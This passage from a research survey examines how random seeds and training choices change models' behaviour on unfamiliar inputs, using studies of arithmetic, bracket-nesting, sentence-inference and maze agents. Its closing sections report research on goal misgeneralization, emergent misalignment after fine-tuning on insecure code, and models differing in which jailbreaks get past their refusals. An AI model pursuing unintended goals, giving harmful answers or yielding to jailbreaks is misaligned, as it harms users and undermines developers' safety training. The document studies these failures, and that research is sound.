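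The language-model results are averages over three seeds. The main scores count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts is correct, though the pattern was similar for single attempts. Neither experiment tested longer inputs, and both measured average accuracy, so they don't show that longer reasoning makes runs more alike.

### A narrower spread with almost the same average

Goo and colleagues found the opposite in the recurrent hybrids they studied, where the spread narrowed but the average hardly changed. At each token, their basic model computes a proposed update to its stored state. In the modified version, attention in the top layer compares this update with the previous 40 proposed updates and adds a small correction before the model stores the result. A third version instead uses the longer attention window to read representations that already include the stored state.

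They trained seven seeds of each version on sequences of up to 40 numbers. These are the final accuracies at length 80, where guessing gives 20%:

| Seed | Basic model | Attention to updates | Attention to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 83.4% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 43 | 85.6% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| 44 | 44.1% | 65.7% | 78.3% |
| 45 | 86.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| 46 | 33.1% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| 47 | 86.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% |
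| 48 | 65.2% | 61.5% | 69.9% |

Attention to updates lowered five of the seven scores but raised the two worst by more than 20 points each. All seven modified models scored above 60% and one scored above 80%, while five of the basic models scored above 60% and four scored above 80%. Which design is better depends on what someone needs. Someone who can train several models and test them on long sequences, for example, might prefer the basic one.

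Goo and colleagues chose the strength of the correction partly because it gave a small spread on the first three seeds, which could exaggerate the benefit. But the benefit also appears on the four later seeds, where the standard deviation is about 10 points with attention to updates and 25 without it.

Attention to states did even better in the top layer, averaging 75% with a standard deviation of 6 points. But in the bottom layer it reduced accuracy to chance in all three seeds tested, while attention to updates still averaged 63%.

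None of the three versions extrapolated much further. At length 160 they averaged 30% to 33%, with standard deviations of about 15 points. At length 320 the averages were close to 20%, and the standard deviations fell to between 3 and 6 points because nearly all the runs had failed.

### What a result should report

The seven runs of each version also show how much a conclusion can depend on the way a paper summarizes its runs:

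| Summary at length 80 | Basic model | Attention to updates | Attention to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 86.6% | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average of best five | 81.4% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Median | 83.4% | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| Average of all seven | 69.2% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| Worst run | 33.1% | 61.5% | 68.2% |

The basic model ranks first on three of these summaries and last on the other two. A paper that lists every run's score lets readers choose the summary that suits their purpose, and a table of seven or even 50 scores takes up little space. The paper should also state the total number of training seeds, including any it left out.

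*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) averages results from the five best seeds for each task among those with 100% accuracy at the training lengths. Requiring 100% accuracy makes sense for studying what happens to models that have fit their training lengths, but keeping only the best five of those excludes some of the failures that need to be counted when measuring dependability.

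Test lengths matter for the same reason. The three recurrent designs look almost identical at length 40 and about equally bad at length 320, so testing only those two lengths would have missed the difference at 80. Testing at several lengths also shows whether a remedy extends the range of lengths a model handles or only makes training runs more consistent within that range.

Finally, a paper should explain how it chose its checkpoints and settings, including whether it used longer inputs. Goo and colleagues report results under two rules for choosing checkpoints. With the final checkpoint of each run, attention to updates has a slightly higher average than the basic model at length 80. With the checkpoint that has the lowest loss at length 40, the basic model leads by 74.9% to 71.8%.

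## Can behavior on new inputs be predicted from inside the training range?

Choosing a model or checkpoint by its score on longer inputs requires longer inputs with known answers. Without them, any clue to how a model will behave has to come from inputs like those in training, where scores are too close to perfect to distinguish the models. Early errors in permutation tracking and the tree-structure score in question formation are two such clues.

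In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Victoria Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on data that fit two different rules. They recorded each model's attention on familiar inputs and tried to predict from it which rule the model would follow on inputs where the rules disagree.

### Equal counts or proper nesting

Each input is a string of up to 40 parentheses, and the model has to answer true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

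The two rules give the string "())(" different labels. It has two parentheses of each kind, so it is true under the equal-count rule. But its first three symbols include one opening parenthesis and two closing ones, so it is false under the nesting rule. The third position is a violation, meaning a point where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones.

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules, and the other half have unequal counts and satisfy neither. The 1,000 out-of-distribution strings all have equal counts but are not properly nested, a combination that never appears in the training data. A model scores 100% on them if it always follows the nesting rule and 0% if it always follows the equal-count rule. The table also includes a cruder rule that some models used, which depends only on the first symbol.

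| String | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | True | Training |
|)) | False | False | True | Training |
|)( | True | False | True | New |
| )()( | True | False | False | New |

### Three groups of models

The 270 models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. Each combination had fifteen runs, one for each pairing of five sets of initial weights with three data orders. Every model got at least 99% of familiar strings right.

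On the new strings, 66 models scored exactly 0%, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28 models, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90%, but only three of them reached 100%. Depth and weight decay had large effects, while the number of heads made no significant difference. In the most extreme cases, changing only the random initial weights or only the random data order moved the score by more than 90 points.

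A simple construction shows why the nesting rule needs a second layer. If each opening parenthesis counts as +1 and each closing one as −1, the first layer can compute the average of the symbols up to each position. For "())(", the averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, and the negative average marks the violation. A second layer can then check whether any position has a negative average. A one-layer model gives its answer at the end of the string, where it can average all the symbols but has no running averages to check.

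A third group of 18 models, all with one layer, scored about 55%, which is close to chance, but they gave nearly identical answers to the same strings. They answered true if the string began with an opening parenthesis and false if it began with a closing one.

The 55% is the share of test strings that begin with a closing parenthesis, which are the only ones the first-symbol rule gets right. Half of all equal-count strings of 20 symbols begin this way, and none of those is properly nested. The test leaves out the properly nested strings, which make up 1/11 of the total, so the share rises from half to 55% (1/2 divided by 10/11).

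### A leftover circuit

On familiar strings, the first-symbol rule would score about 75%, because half of the strings with unequal counts begin with an opening parenthesis. The 18 models scored at least 99% on these strings, so they can't have relied on that rule alone. Victoria Li and colleagues suggest that the models contained a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that was useful early in training and remained after the model learned a better method.

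To see how such a circuit could stay hidden, suppose a model adds two scores and answers true if the total is positive. Its counting part gives +1 if the counts are equal and −10 if they are not. Its older first-symbol part gives +2 for an opening parenthesis and −2 for a closing one.

Properly nested strings always begin with an opening parenthesis, so they get 1 + 2 = 3. Strings with unequal counts get −8 or −12. Every training string is therefore classified correctly, and the first-symbol part never changes the answer. But a new string with equal counts gets 3 if it begins with an opening parenthesis and −1 if it begins with a closing one, so the first symbol decides the answer. Training never penalizes this dependence on the first symbol because no training string has equal counts and begins with a closing parenthesis.

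Weight decay would gradually shrink the first-symbol part, since counting alone is enough. Consistent with this, all 18 models came from the 30 one-layer models without weight decay, and all 60 one-layer models with weight decay followed the equal-count rule. One-layer models that eventually learned the equal-count rule also often passed through a stage of about 55% accuracy, and saved checkpoints from this stage almost always classified new strings by their first symbol. Deeper models passed through similar scores without following the first-symbol rule. The circuit remains a hypothesis based on the models' behavior, because the researchers did not isolate it in the weights.

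A shortcut learned early in training can remain part of a model's later solution. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studied BERT, an older Google language model, after further training to judge whether one sentence implies another. A common shortcut is to answer yes if the sentences share many words. This wrongly gives yes for "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", and BERT learned to handle such pairs only late in training.

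Bhaskar and colleagues removed parts of the trained model in many different ways while keeping its answers on ordinary pairs as close as possible to the original model's. Nine attention heads remained in every reduced network, including the networks that followed the shortcut completely. Four of the nine attended to words that occurred in both sentences. Removing these nine heads from the full model sharply lowered its accuracy on the difficult pairs, so the heads that developed later seem to build on the early ones.

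### Attention heads that track nesting

To predict which rule a model would follow, Victoria Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They said a head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions, whichever group gets more. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

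Nearly all of these heads were of two types:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always attend more to violations. In "())(", such a head gives the third symbol more attention than any other.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend more to violations only if the string ends on one. Since "())(" ends with equal counts, such a head gives the third symbol less attention than any other.

Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% only violation-detecting heads, and 8% both. None of these heads were in the first layer, so one-layer models had none.

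Familiar strings can reveal these heads because strings with unequal counts often contain nesting violations. Counting is enough to answer correctly on these strings, so a head that tracks the violations anyway suggests that the model calculates something about nesting.

### How well the heads predict the rule

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, having a head whose attention was hierarchical on familiar strings was a strong sign of the nesting rule. Of the models with such a head, 96% scored above 50% on the new strings. But only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had such a head, so the sign missed many. Sorting heads by their attention on the new strings instead lowered these figures to 94% and 53%.

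Victoria Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out models. They scored each predictor by AUROC, which measures how often it ranks a randomly chosen model from the nesting group above a randomly chosen model from outside it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. They compared predictions based on the hierarchical heads with predictions based on general attention statistics, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, and with predictions based on the model's depth, width and weight decay alone.

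| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the first column, they fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen models and tested them on the other 120. The training settings alone predicted best, so someone who already had results from similar models would not have needed to look inside the new ones to make this prediction. Depth explains part of the heads' predictive success, because one-layer models have no such heads and never follow the nesting rule.

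The second column is more relevant to differences between seeds. Here the researchers held out all 30 models with one combination of depth and weight decay, and repeated this for the six combinations that produced both outcomes. The models in each group differed only in width, which had little effect, and in random seed. The training settings were almost useless for predicting which of these runs had learned the nesting rule, while the attention patterns still gave some information. But a score of 0.73 is much too low to judge a single model reliably.

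### The same test on question formation

The second test used 79 question-formation models that differed essentially only in random seed. All were perfect on familiar sentences, which fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule.

Victoria Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that, just before the question began, put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had at least one such head, and 76% of these models favored the hierarchical rule on new sentences. Of all the models that favored the rule, 85% had such a head. The AUROC on held-out models was 0.76.

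These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head favored the hierarchical rule (76%), as did about 8 of the 20 without one (40%). But predicting the hierarchical rule for every model would already have been right for about 53 of the 79 models, or 67%. Predicting it only for models with such a head would have been right for about 72%.

It is also unclear what these heads detect. In the familiar sentences, the main auxiliary is always the first one too, so a head that attends to one attends to the other. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with an imagined translation model. In its training data, all doctors are male and all males are doctors. If a neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article, the training data can't show whether the neuron responds to "doctor", which would be a bias,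 or to "male", which would not. Likewise, familiar questions alone can't justify calling a head a main-auxiliary detector, and the evidence for that name comes from how models with such heads treat new sentences.

### Removing the heads

If hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should make models follow it less. Victoria Li and colleagues forced every head in the parentheses models to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, which makes sense, since counting requires just an average over the string.

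Accuracy on new strings changed much more. It fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but rose in models with sign-matching heads, which followed the nesting rule more often without their attention patterns. Sign-matching heads indicate that a model follows the nesting rule, yet they apparently interfere with it. Changing one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, gave the same result.

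For this comparison, the researchers sorted the heads by their behavior on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favored violations on the new ones. When the researchers instead sorted the heads by their behavior on familiar strings, removing either type tended to lower accuracy on the new strings. The reversal therefore doesn't clearly hold when heads are sorted the way someone would sort them to make a prediction in advance.

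Across models, the effect of removing an attention head correlated at only 0.24 between familiar and new strings. A head that seems unnecessary on familiar strings may therefore matter a great deal on new ones. Victoria Li and colleagues suggest that models may contain backup circuits that compensate for a lost head on familiar strings but work less reliably on new ones.

In question formation, removing the predictive heads changed average accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

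### Prediction without causation

A feature can predict an outcome without causing it if the two share a cause. Victoria Li and colleagues mention red hair, which studies have linked to differences in how people respond to painkillers. Hair color can help predict the response, even though dyeing someone's hair would not change it. Similarly, whatever leads a model to learn the nesting rule may also produce sign-matching heads as a side effect. These heads are probably not leftovers like the first-symbol circuit, because they were more common in models trained with weight decay.

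We can't learn how to improve a model from this kind of indicator. Training a model to have more sign-matching heads might not make it follow the nesting rule, and could even make it follow the rule less. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 also suggests that a correlation found in one group of models may disappear in another.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare signs of how a model will handle new inputs to medical markers like cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease before they understood the biology. They measured how image classifiers' vectors for each familiar class spread out. Classifiers whose vectors spread across fewer dimensions within each class tended to do worse when researchers reused their features for new classes.

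Chou and colleagues then applied their measures to publicly available image models, each released in two versions. The measures correctly predicted which version would do better on a new dataset in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with the higher accuracy on its original task was right only 37% of the time. But when the new images showed familiar classes with noise or blur added, accuracy on the original images was the best predictor. So a marker that works for one kind of new input may be a poor choice for another.

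### Many attention patterns for one language

There is a good reason to distrust explanations based on attention. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied models that generate strings of properly nested brackets of several types in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must know which opening bracket is still unmatched, so one might expect attention to focus on that bracket.

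Wen and colleagues proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, a two-layer transformer can be correct at every length as long as matched pairs of brackets cancel out and don't affect later predictions. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including equal attention to every earlier token.

Training also produced very different attention patterns in models that were all at least 97% accurate on familiar strings. These models had two layers with one head per layer and were trained from 40 sets of initial weights. On one example string, the average difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one. Completely random patterns would differ by 2.85 on the same measure.

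This is a serious objection to inferring a model's algorithm from one head. A model without a hierarchical head may still follow the nesting rule in another way, as about a third of the models that favored that rule did. The objection is weaker against a statistical prediction, which only requires hierarchical heads to be more common among models that favor the nesting rule than among those that don't.

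Wen and colleagues also found an internal measure that does relate to accuracy on longer strings. In models with a specially restricted first layer, they measured how far matched pairs of brackets were from cancelling out. Models whose pairs were further from cancelling out were less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Training models to give the same predictions with and without extra matched pairs brought the pairs closer to cancelling out and improved accuracy. The measure worked because theory had already established what a correct solution must do.

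### When causal features predict better

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 would answer particular questions correctly. Features with a known causal role were the most reliable predictors on unfamiliar inputs, which seems to conflict with the sign-matching result.

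In one task that Huang and colleagues studied, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had located the part of the model's vectors that carries the results of the comparisons. For each new question, they copied that part into the model's processing of other questions that it had answered correctly. If the copied part consistently led to the answer that the known mechanism implies, they predicted that the model had answered the new question correctly.

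Changing the currency sign from dollars to lira lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. A classifier that used the vectors at the last token of the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.96 on familiar questions, but only 0.63 with the new sign. The copying method's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Across the five tasks, the copying method was the best in eight of ten out-of-distribution tests.

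Huang and colleagues predicted which of one model's answers are right by checking whether the model is still using a mechanism that worked before. Victoria Li and colleagues predicted which of two rules each of many models follows, so they could use any feature that tends to accompany a rule. Causal features can be better predictors on average even though some useful predictors are not causes.

A causal role isn't enough to make part of a model a good predictor either. Huang and colleagues found parts of early layers that strongly affected the model's answers but only weakly predicted whether those answers were right. This is probably because the model calculates these parts correctly even when it later makes a mistake.

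### What a predictor needs

The parentheses study had three advantages that studies of other problems may lack. Victoria Li and colleagues had hundreds of trained models, so they could distinguish a real association from a coincidence. They knew the rival rules, so they knew what to look for in the attention. They also knew how each model answered the new strings, so they could check which signs predicted those answers. For question formation, they had to define a new kind of head and check it against another set of known results.

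The general attention statistics require the least knowledge of the rules, and they predicted the nesting rule about as well as the hierarchical heads did. But fitting a predictor to them still requires models labeled as successes or failures. Addition would be a good task for testing this approach, because Zhao and colleagues have already recorded which of their many runs could add longer numbers.

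The models used to test a predictor should also resemble those it will be used on. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) ranked 48 image classifiers by how similar each one's circuits for the same class were across different styles of image. The ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure that compares activations instead of circuits. But these classifiers differed in architecture and training method, so ranking them well doesn't show that the score could distinguish two seeds of the same design. The parentheses study shows how much easier it can be to rank different designs than to distinguish seeds of the same one.

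On the parentheses task, testing a model on 1,000 new strings is easier and more accurate than inspecting its attention. A predictor is useful when the new inputs or their correct answers aren't available. But nobody can then check its prediction directly, so confidence in it has to come from how well the predictor worked on earlier models and other kinds of new input.

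## How much do these small cases say about large models?

Most of the models that failed on long sums or moved the wrong auxiliary were small, and researchers had trained them from scratch on artificial tasks. They illustrate an argument that applies to models of any size:

1. Many different functions fit the training data and score equally well on new inputs of the same kind.
2. Some of these functions give very different answers on other kinds of input.
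3. Ordinary training does not reliably pick the function that the developers want.

If all three claims are true, a high in-distribution score is weak evidence of how a model behaves outside its training distribution. The first claim is hard to deny for any flexible network. The other two depend on the inputs and the training, so we need experiments to find out how far they hold for larger models and more natural data.

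### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues stated the argument in general form in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

Suppose that two features, *a* and *b*, are equal in every training example, and that the right answer is *a*. A model that computes *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* is then correct for any value of *w*, and more examples of the same kind will never determine *w*. If two runs end up with the values *w*₁ and *w*₂, their answers differ by

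(*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*a* − *b*).

The difference is zero on every training example, but on an input with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 it is *w*₁ − *w*₂, which could be large.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failure, in which using the wrong feature improves a model's score on the training data. In one data set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. A model needs to use the ink to get the best possible score on such photographs, because the marks may reflect information missing from the rest of the image. Every well-trained model should therefore have the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, a model that uses the right feature can score as well as the others, but training may not produce it.

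Stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behavior, can help distinguish structural failure from underspecification. If models trained with different seeds do equally well on ordinary held-out data, structural failure should lower all their stress-test scores together, whereas underspecification should spread the scores out. D'Amour and colleagues made this comparison and found such spreads in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

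Agreement between seeds is harder to interpret. An underspecified pipeline can produce the same wrong answer every time if training is biased strongly enough toward it, as happened with the question-forming models on some data mixes.

### Pretrained models that still differ

Pretraining on large amounts of ordinary data might make models less sensitive to the seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

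On ordinary test sentences, the 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts such as relying on shared words. On pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would score about 50%.

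Results were reasonably consistent across seeds in five of HANS's six main categories. The sixth contains pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer, for which the shared-word shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best copy did little better than guessing. The seed seems to have affected how heavily each copy relied on the shortcut, but no copy clearly mastered the grammar.

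Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found a sharper split in image models. They fine-tuned models to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. Their best models started from CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions. The five runs of each CLIP model started from the same pretrained weights, so they differed only in the order of the training examples.

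A CLIP transformer trained on pairs of squiggles had a median accuracy of 99.6% on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on handwritten characters, colored shapes and photographs. But one of its five runs did much worse on all three unfamiliar kinds of object. Two of the five runs of a different type of CLIP network, trained on handwritten characters, also did worse than the rest. These two setups generalized best. A CLIP transformer trained on photographs had a median of 100% on new photographs but 50% on squiggles, the same as guessing. As with the SCAN commands, the seed mattered most when a setup could succeed but didn't always.

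Zhao and colleagues studied larger language models from the Qwen2.5 family. Pretraining dozens of them from scratch would have cost too much, so they took pretrained models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and retrained the whole network. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They made 80 copies this way for each mix.

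When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most of the 80 copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters at 10% when they measured loss on the MMLU answers, but the distribution of overall training loss had a single smooth peak, so it would not have revealed the split.

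Partial reinitialization only approximates independent pretraining. The copies shared most of their starting weights, which may have made them more alike than separately pretrained models would be. They also had too little new training to recover all of the original model's ability, so some may have failed at something that every fully pretrained model would have learned. The share of copies that failed is therefore not an estimate of how often pretraining fails.

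The test was also in-distribution, since the training mix included MMLU questions. The experiment shows that models with similar overall loss can differ in one skill, which is a weaker result than finding that they differ on an unfamiliar kind of input.

### Accuracy on the line

Other evidence suggests that scores on familiar inputs can be very informative. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images. In many cases, accuracy on the familiar images closely predicted accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

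| Training images | Unfamiliar test images | *R*² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | Newly collected photos of the same classes | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photos with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet, a larger photo collection | Newly collected photos of the same classes | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
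| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in unfamiliar accuracy that a straight line explains, after a rescaling that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The typical distance from the line is √(1 − *R*²) times the overall spread, or about 5% of the spread for the new CIFAR-10 photos and 68% for the wildlife models trained from scratch. Two models with the same familiar accuracy should therefore do almost equally well on the new CIFAR-10 photos but may differ considerably on the wildlife photos.

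On the CIFAR-10 photos, changing a model's size, regularization, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Several of these choices strongly affected accuracy on long sums, so the photo results are good evidence that instability on one kind of unfamiliar input need not extend to others.

The models' order carries over from the old photos to the new ones better than their scores do. Accuracy can be much lower on the new photos, and we need results from other models to find the line that relates the two accuracies. The scores on familiar inputs must also differ to predict the order. In the addition experiments, every model scores 100% on familiar inputs, so those scores can't rank the models on new ones.

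Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one, models trained to detect tumors in images of breast cancer tissue were tested on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar images scored from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on the new ones. Averaging each model over ten runs did not remove the variation, so the random seed was not its only source. Heavily altering the training images at random reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

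### Why some tests separate models and others don't

The formula for the two features helps explain these results. The answers of two runs differ by (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*a* − *b*), so the runs can disagree only when *a* and *b* differ. In a newly collected photo of a cat, the shape, fur and background probably go together much as they did in training, so a model that recognizes the old cats better is likely to recognize the new ones better too. HANS instead includes sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it.

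Suppose one model always follows the right rule and another always follows a rival rule. On a yes-or-no task, the gap between their scores equals the share of test inputs on which the rules disagree. If the rules disagree on 1% of ordinary inputs, the gap is one percentage point, and other differences between the models could easily outweigh it. On a test containing only inputs on which the rules disagree, the gap is 100 points.

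Models keep their ranking on data from an unfamiliar source as long as such disagreements stay rare or all the models handle them similarly. The tissue images show that a natural shift in the data can also change the ranking. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so a model that relies on color might do badly at a new hospital while one that relies on cell shape does well. This would explain the exception, but the experiments did not establish the cause.

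It is misleading to ask whether a model generalizes "out of distribution" in general. Accuracy on new photos is weak evidence of whether a model follows a rule that matters in only one photo out of a thousand. A stress test can reveal which rule a model follows, but not how often the choice of rule would matter in ordinary use.

### Do larger models agree more?

With 10% MMLU data, all 80 copies of the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or higher, while the smaller model's copies split into clusters. The larger model's copies also split, but at lower shares of MMLU data. A larger model therefore seems to need less data before its runs reach similar scores, though they can still differ on skills that are rare enough in training. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger model also trained for five passes through the data instead of two.

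Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of language models throughout training. Models with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and smaller ones never did. Predictions also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. This is consistent with runs agreeing most where the data constrain them most, but the comparison does not show how much they agree on inputs unlike the training text.

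Models with similar scores can also disagree on individual answers. van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was similar across the ten seeds at each size in PolyPythias. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss that could have been a warning. But agreement between seeds on individual questions was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer about 63% of the time. These models had at most 410 million weights, so larger ones may agree more.

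Fine-tuning larger models can be quite reproducible. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained language models on about 20,000 math problems with long worked solutions and tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model had improved greatly at math, but its scores elsewhere had risen only slightly or fallen. With eight passes, its performance on several other tasks first fell and then rose above the starting level. By the end, its score had risen from 44% to 63% on graduate-level science questions and from 38% to 55% on coding.

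Scores and response lengths were relatively stable when Ren and colleagues repeated the training with different seeds. The dip and recovery also appeared in models from several other families. Someone who stopped after one pass would have underestimated the benefit, much as early stopping hid the late gains in question formation. Repeating that short run with new seeds would probably not have revealed the mistake.

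This is evidence that seeds do not always differ greatly when a model is tested outside its training subject. However, all the runs of a given model started from the same pretrained weights, though the BERT copies did too and still diverged, so a shared start does not guarantee agreement. The science and coding tests were new only compared with the fine-tuning data, because pretraining had already given the models much of the knowledge they needed. No part of the test was designed to distinguish between two rules that fit the math solutions equally well.

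### From skills to goals

AI safety researchers also worry about models that remain competent in new situations but use their skills for the wrong purpose. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from capability misgeneralization, in which the model acts incompetently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. An addition model that makes mistakes at 60 digits has a capability failure. A question-forming model that consistently applies the linear rule is more like a model with the wrong goal, though it is a stretch to say it has a goal at all.

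A standard example is a game-playing agent that learns to reach a coin. When researchers move the coin, the agent still avoids enemies and moves through the level skillfully but ignores the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent can cause worse outcomes. Making the agent more skilled might also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

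#### Maze agents that prefer different objects

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that the seed can affect an agent's apparent goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Most agents still moved efficiently, but some preferred the line and others the gem. The training runs differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes.

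The agents' apparent preference for a shape was often a preference for a color channel. A computer image stores yellow as a combination of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, those with a preference split roughly evenly. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, which an observer might take to show whether an agent had learned to seek yellow things or lines.

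They also trained 512 agents to find a white line and looked for unusual behavior. Only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A behavior that occurs once in 500 training runs has only about a 2% chance of appearing in ten. However, the researchers looked for outliers across many tests, so it is not surprising that they found an agent that was unique in some way.

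Apparent goals also depend on training history in partly predictable ways. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach one object or two different objects in succession. They then offered the agents 276 unfamiliar pairs of objects. Using one score per object for each agent, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly coherent, although nothing in training required this.

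Brown and Young also predicted choices from training history alone. In their model, training on a red cross raises the values of "red" and "cross" until their total reaches a certain level. If earlier training has already made "cross" valuable, "red" gains less value. This fits their finding that goals from the first stage persist and can inhibit new ones. They trained only one seed per agent, so they could not measure how much agents with the same history would differ. But predictions from history alone would have been poor if the seed had mattered more than the history.

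#### Dispositions in language models

Experiments on language models have also begun to measure how harmful behavior varies across seeds. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this effect in 12 open models, using two seeds for each. The effect was statistically significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others.

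Two seeds per model are too few to tell whether the seed made a difference in those three. In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, for example, training on insecure code lowered alignment scores by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, on a ten-point scale. Only the larger drop was significant, but chance could produce some of the difference between them.

The timing is more informative, because the affected models had already learned 93% of the coding task, on average, at the last checkpoint before the effect became detectable. In the largest Qwen3 model, that checkpoint was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. As with long sums, behavior on other inputs could change considerably while the score on the trained task barely moved. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to superficial features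 of the training data, so the size of the effect may depend on details that have little to do with harmful content.

Differences between pretraining runs may matter more. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models from different pretraining runs, given the same safety training, differ noticeably in which harmful requests they fail to refuse, even when the pretraining data was the same.

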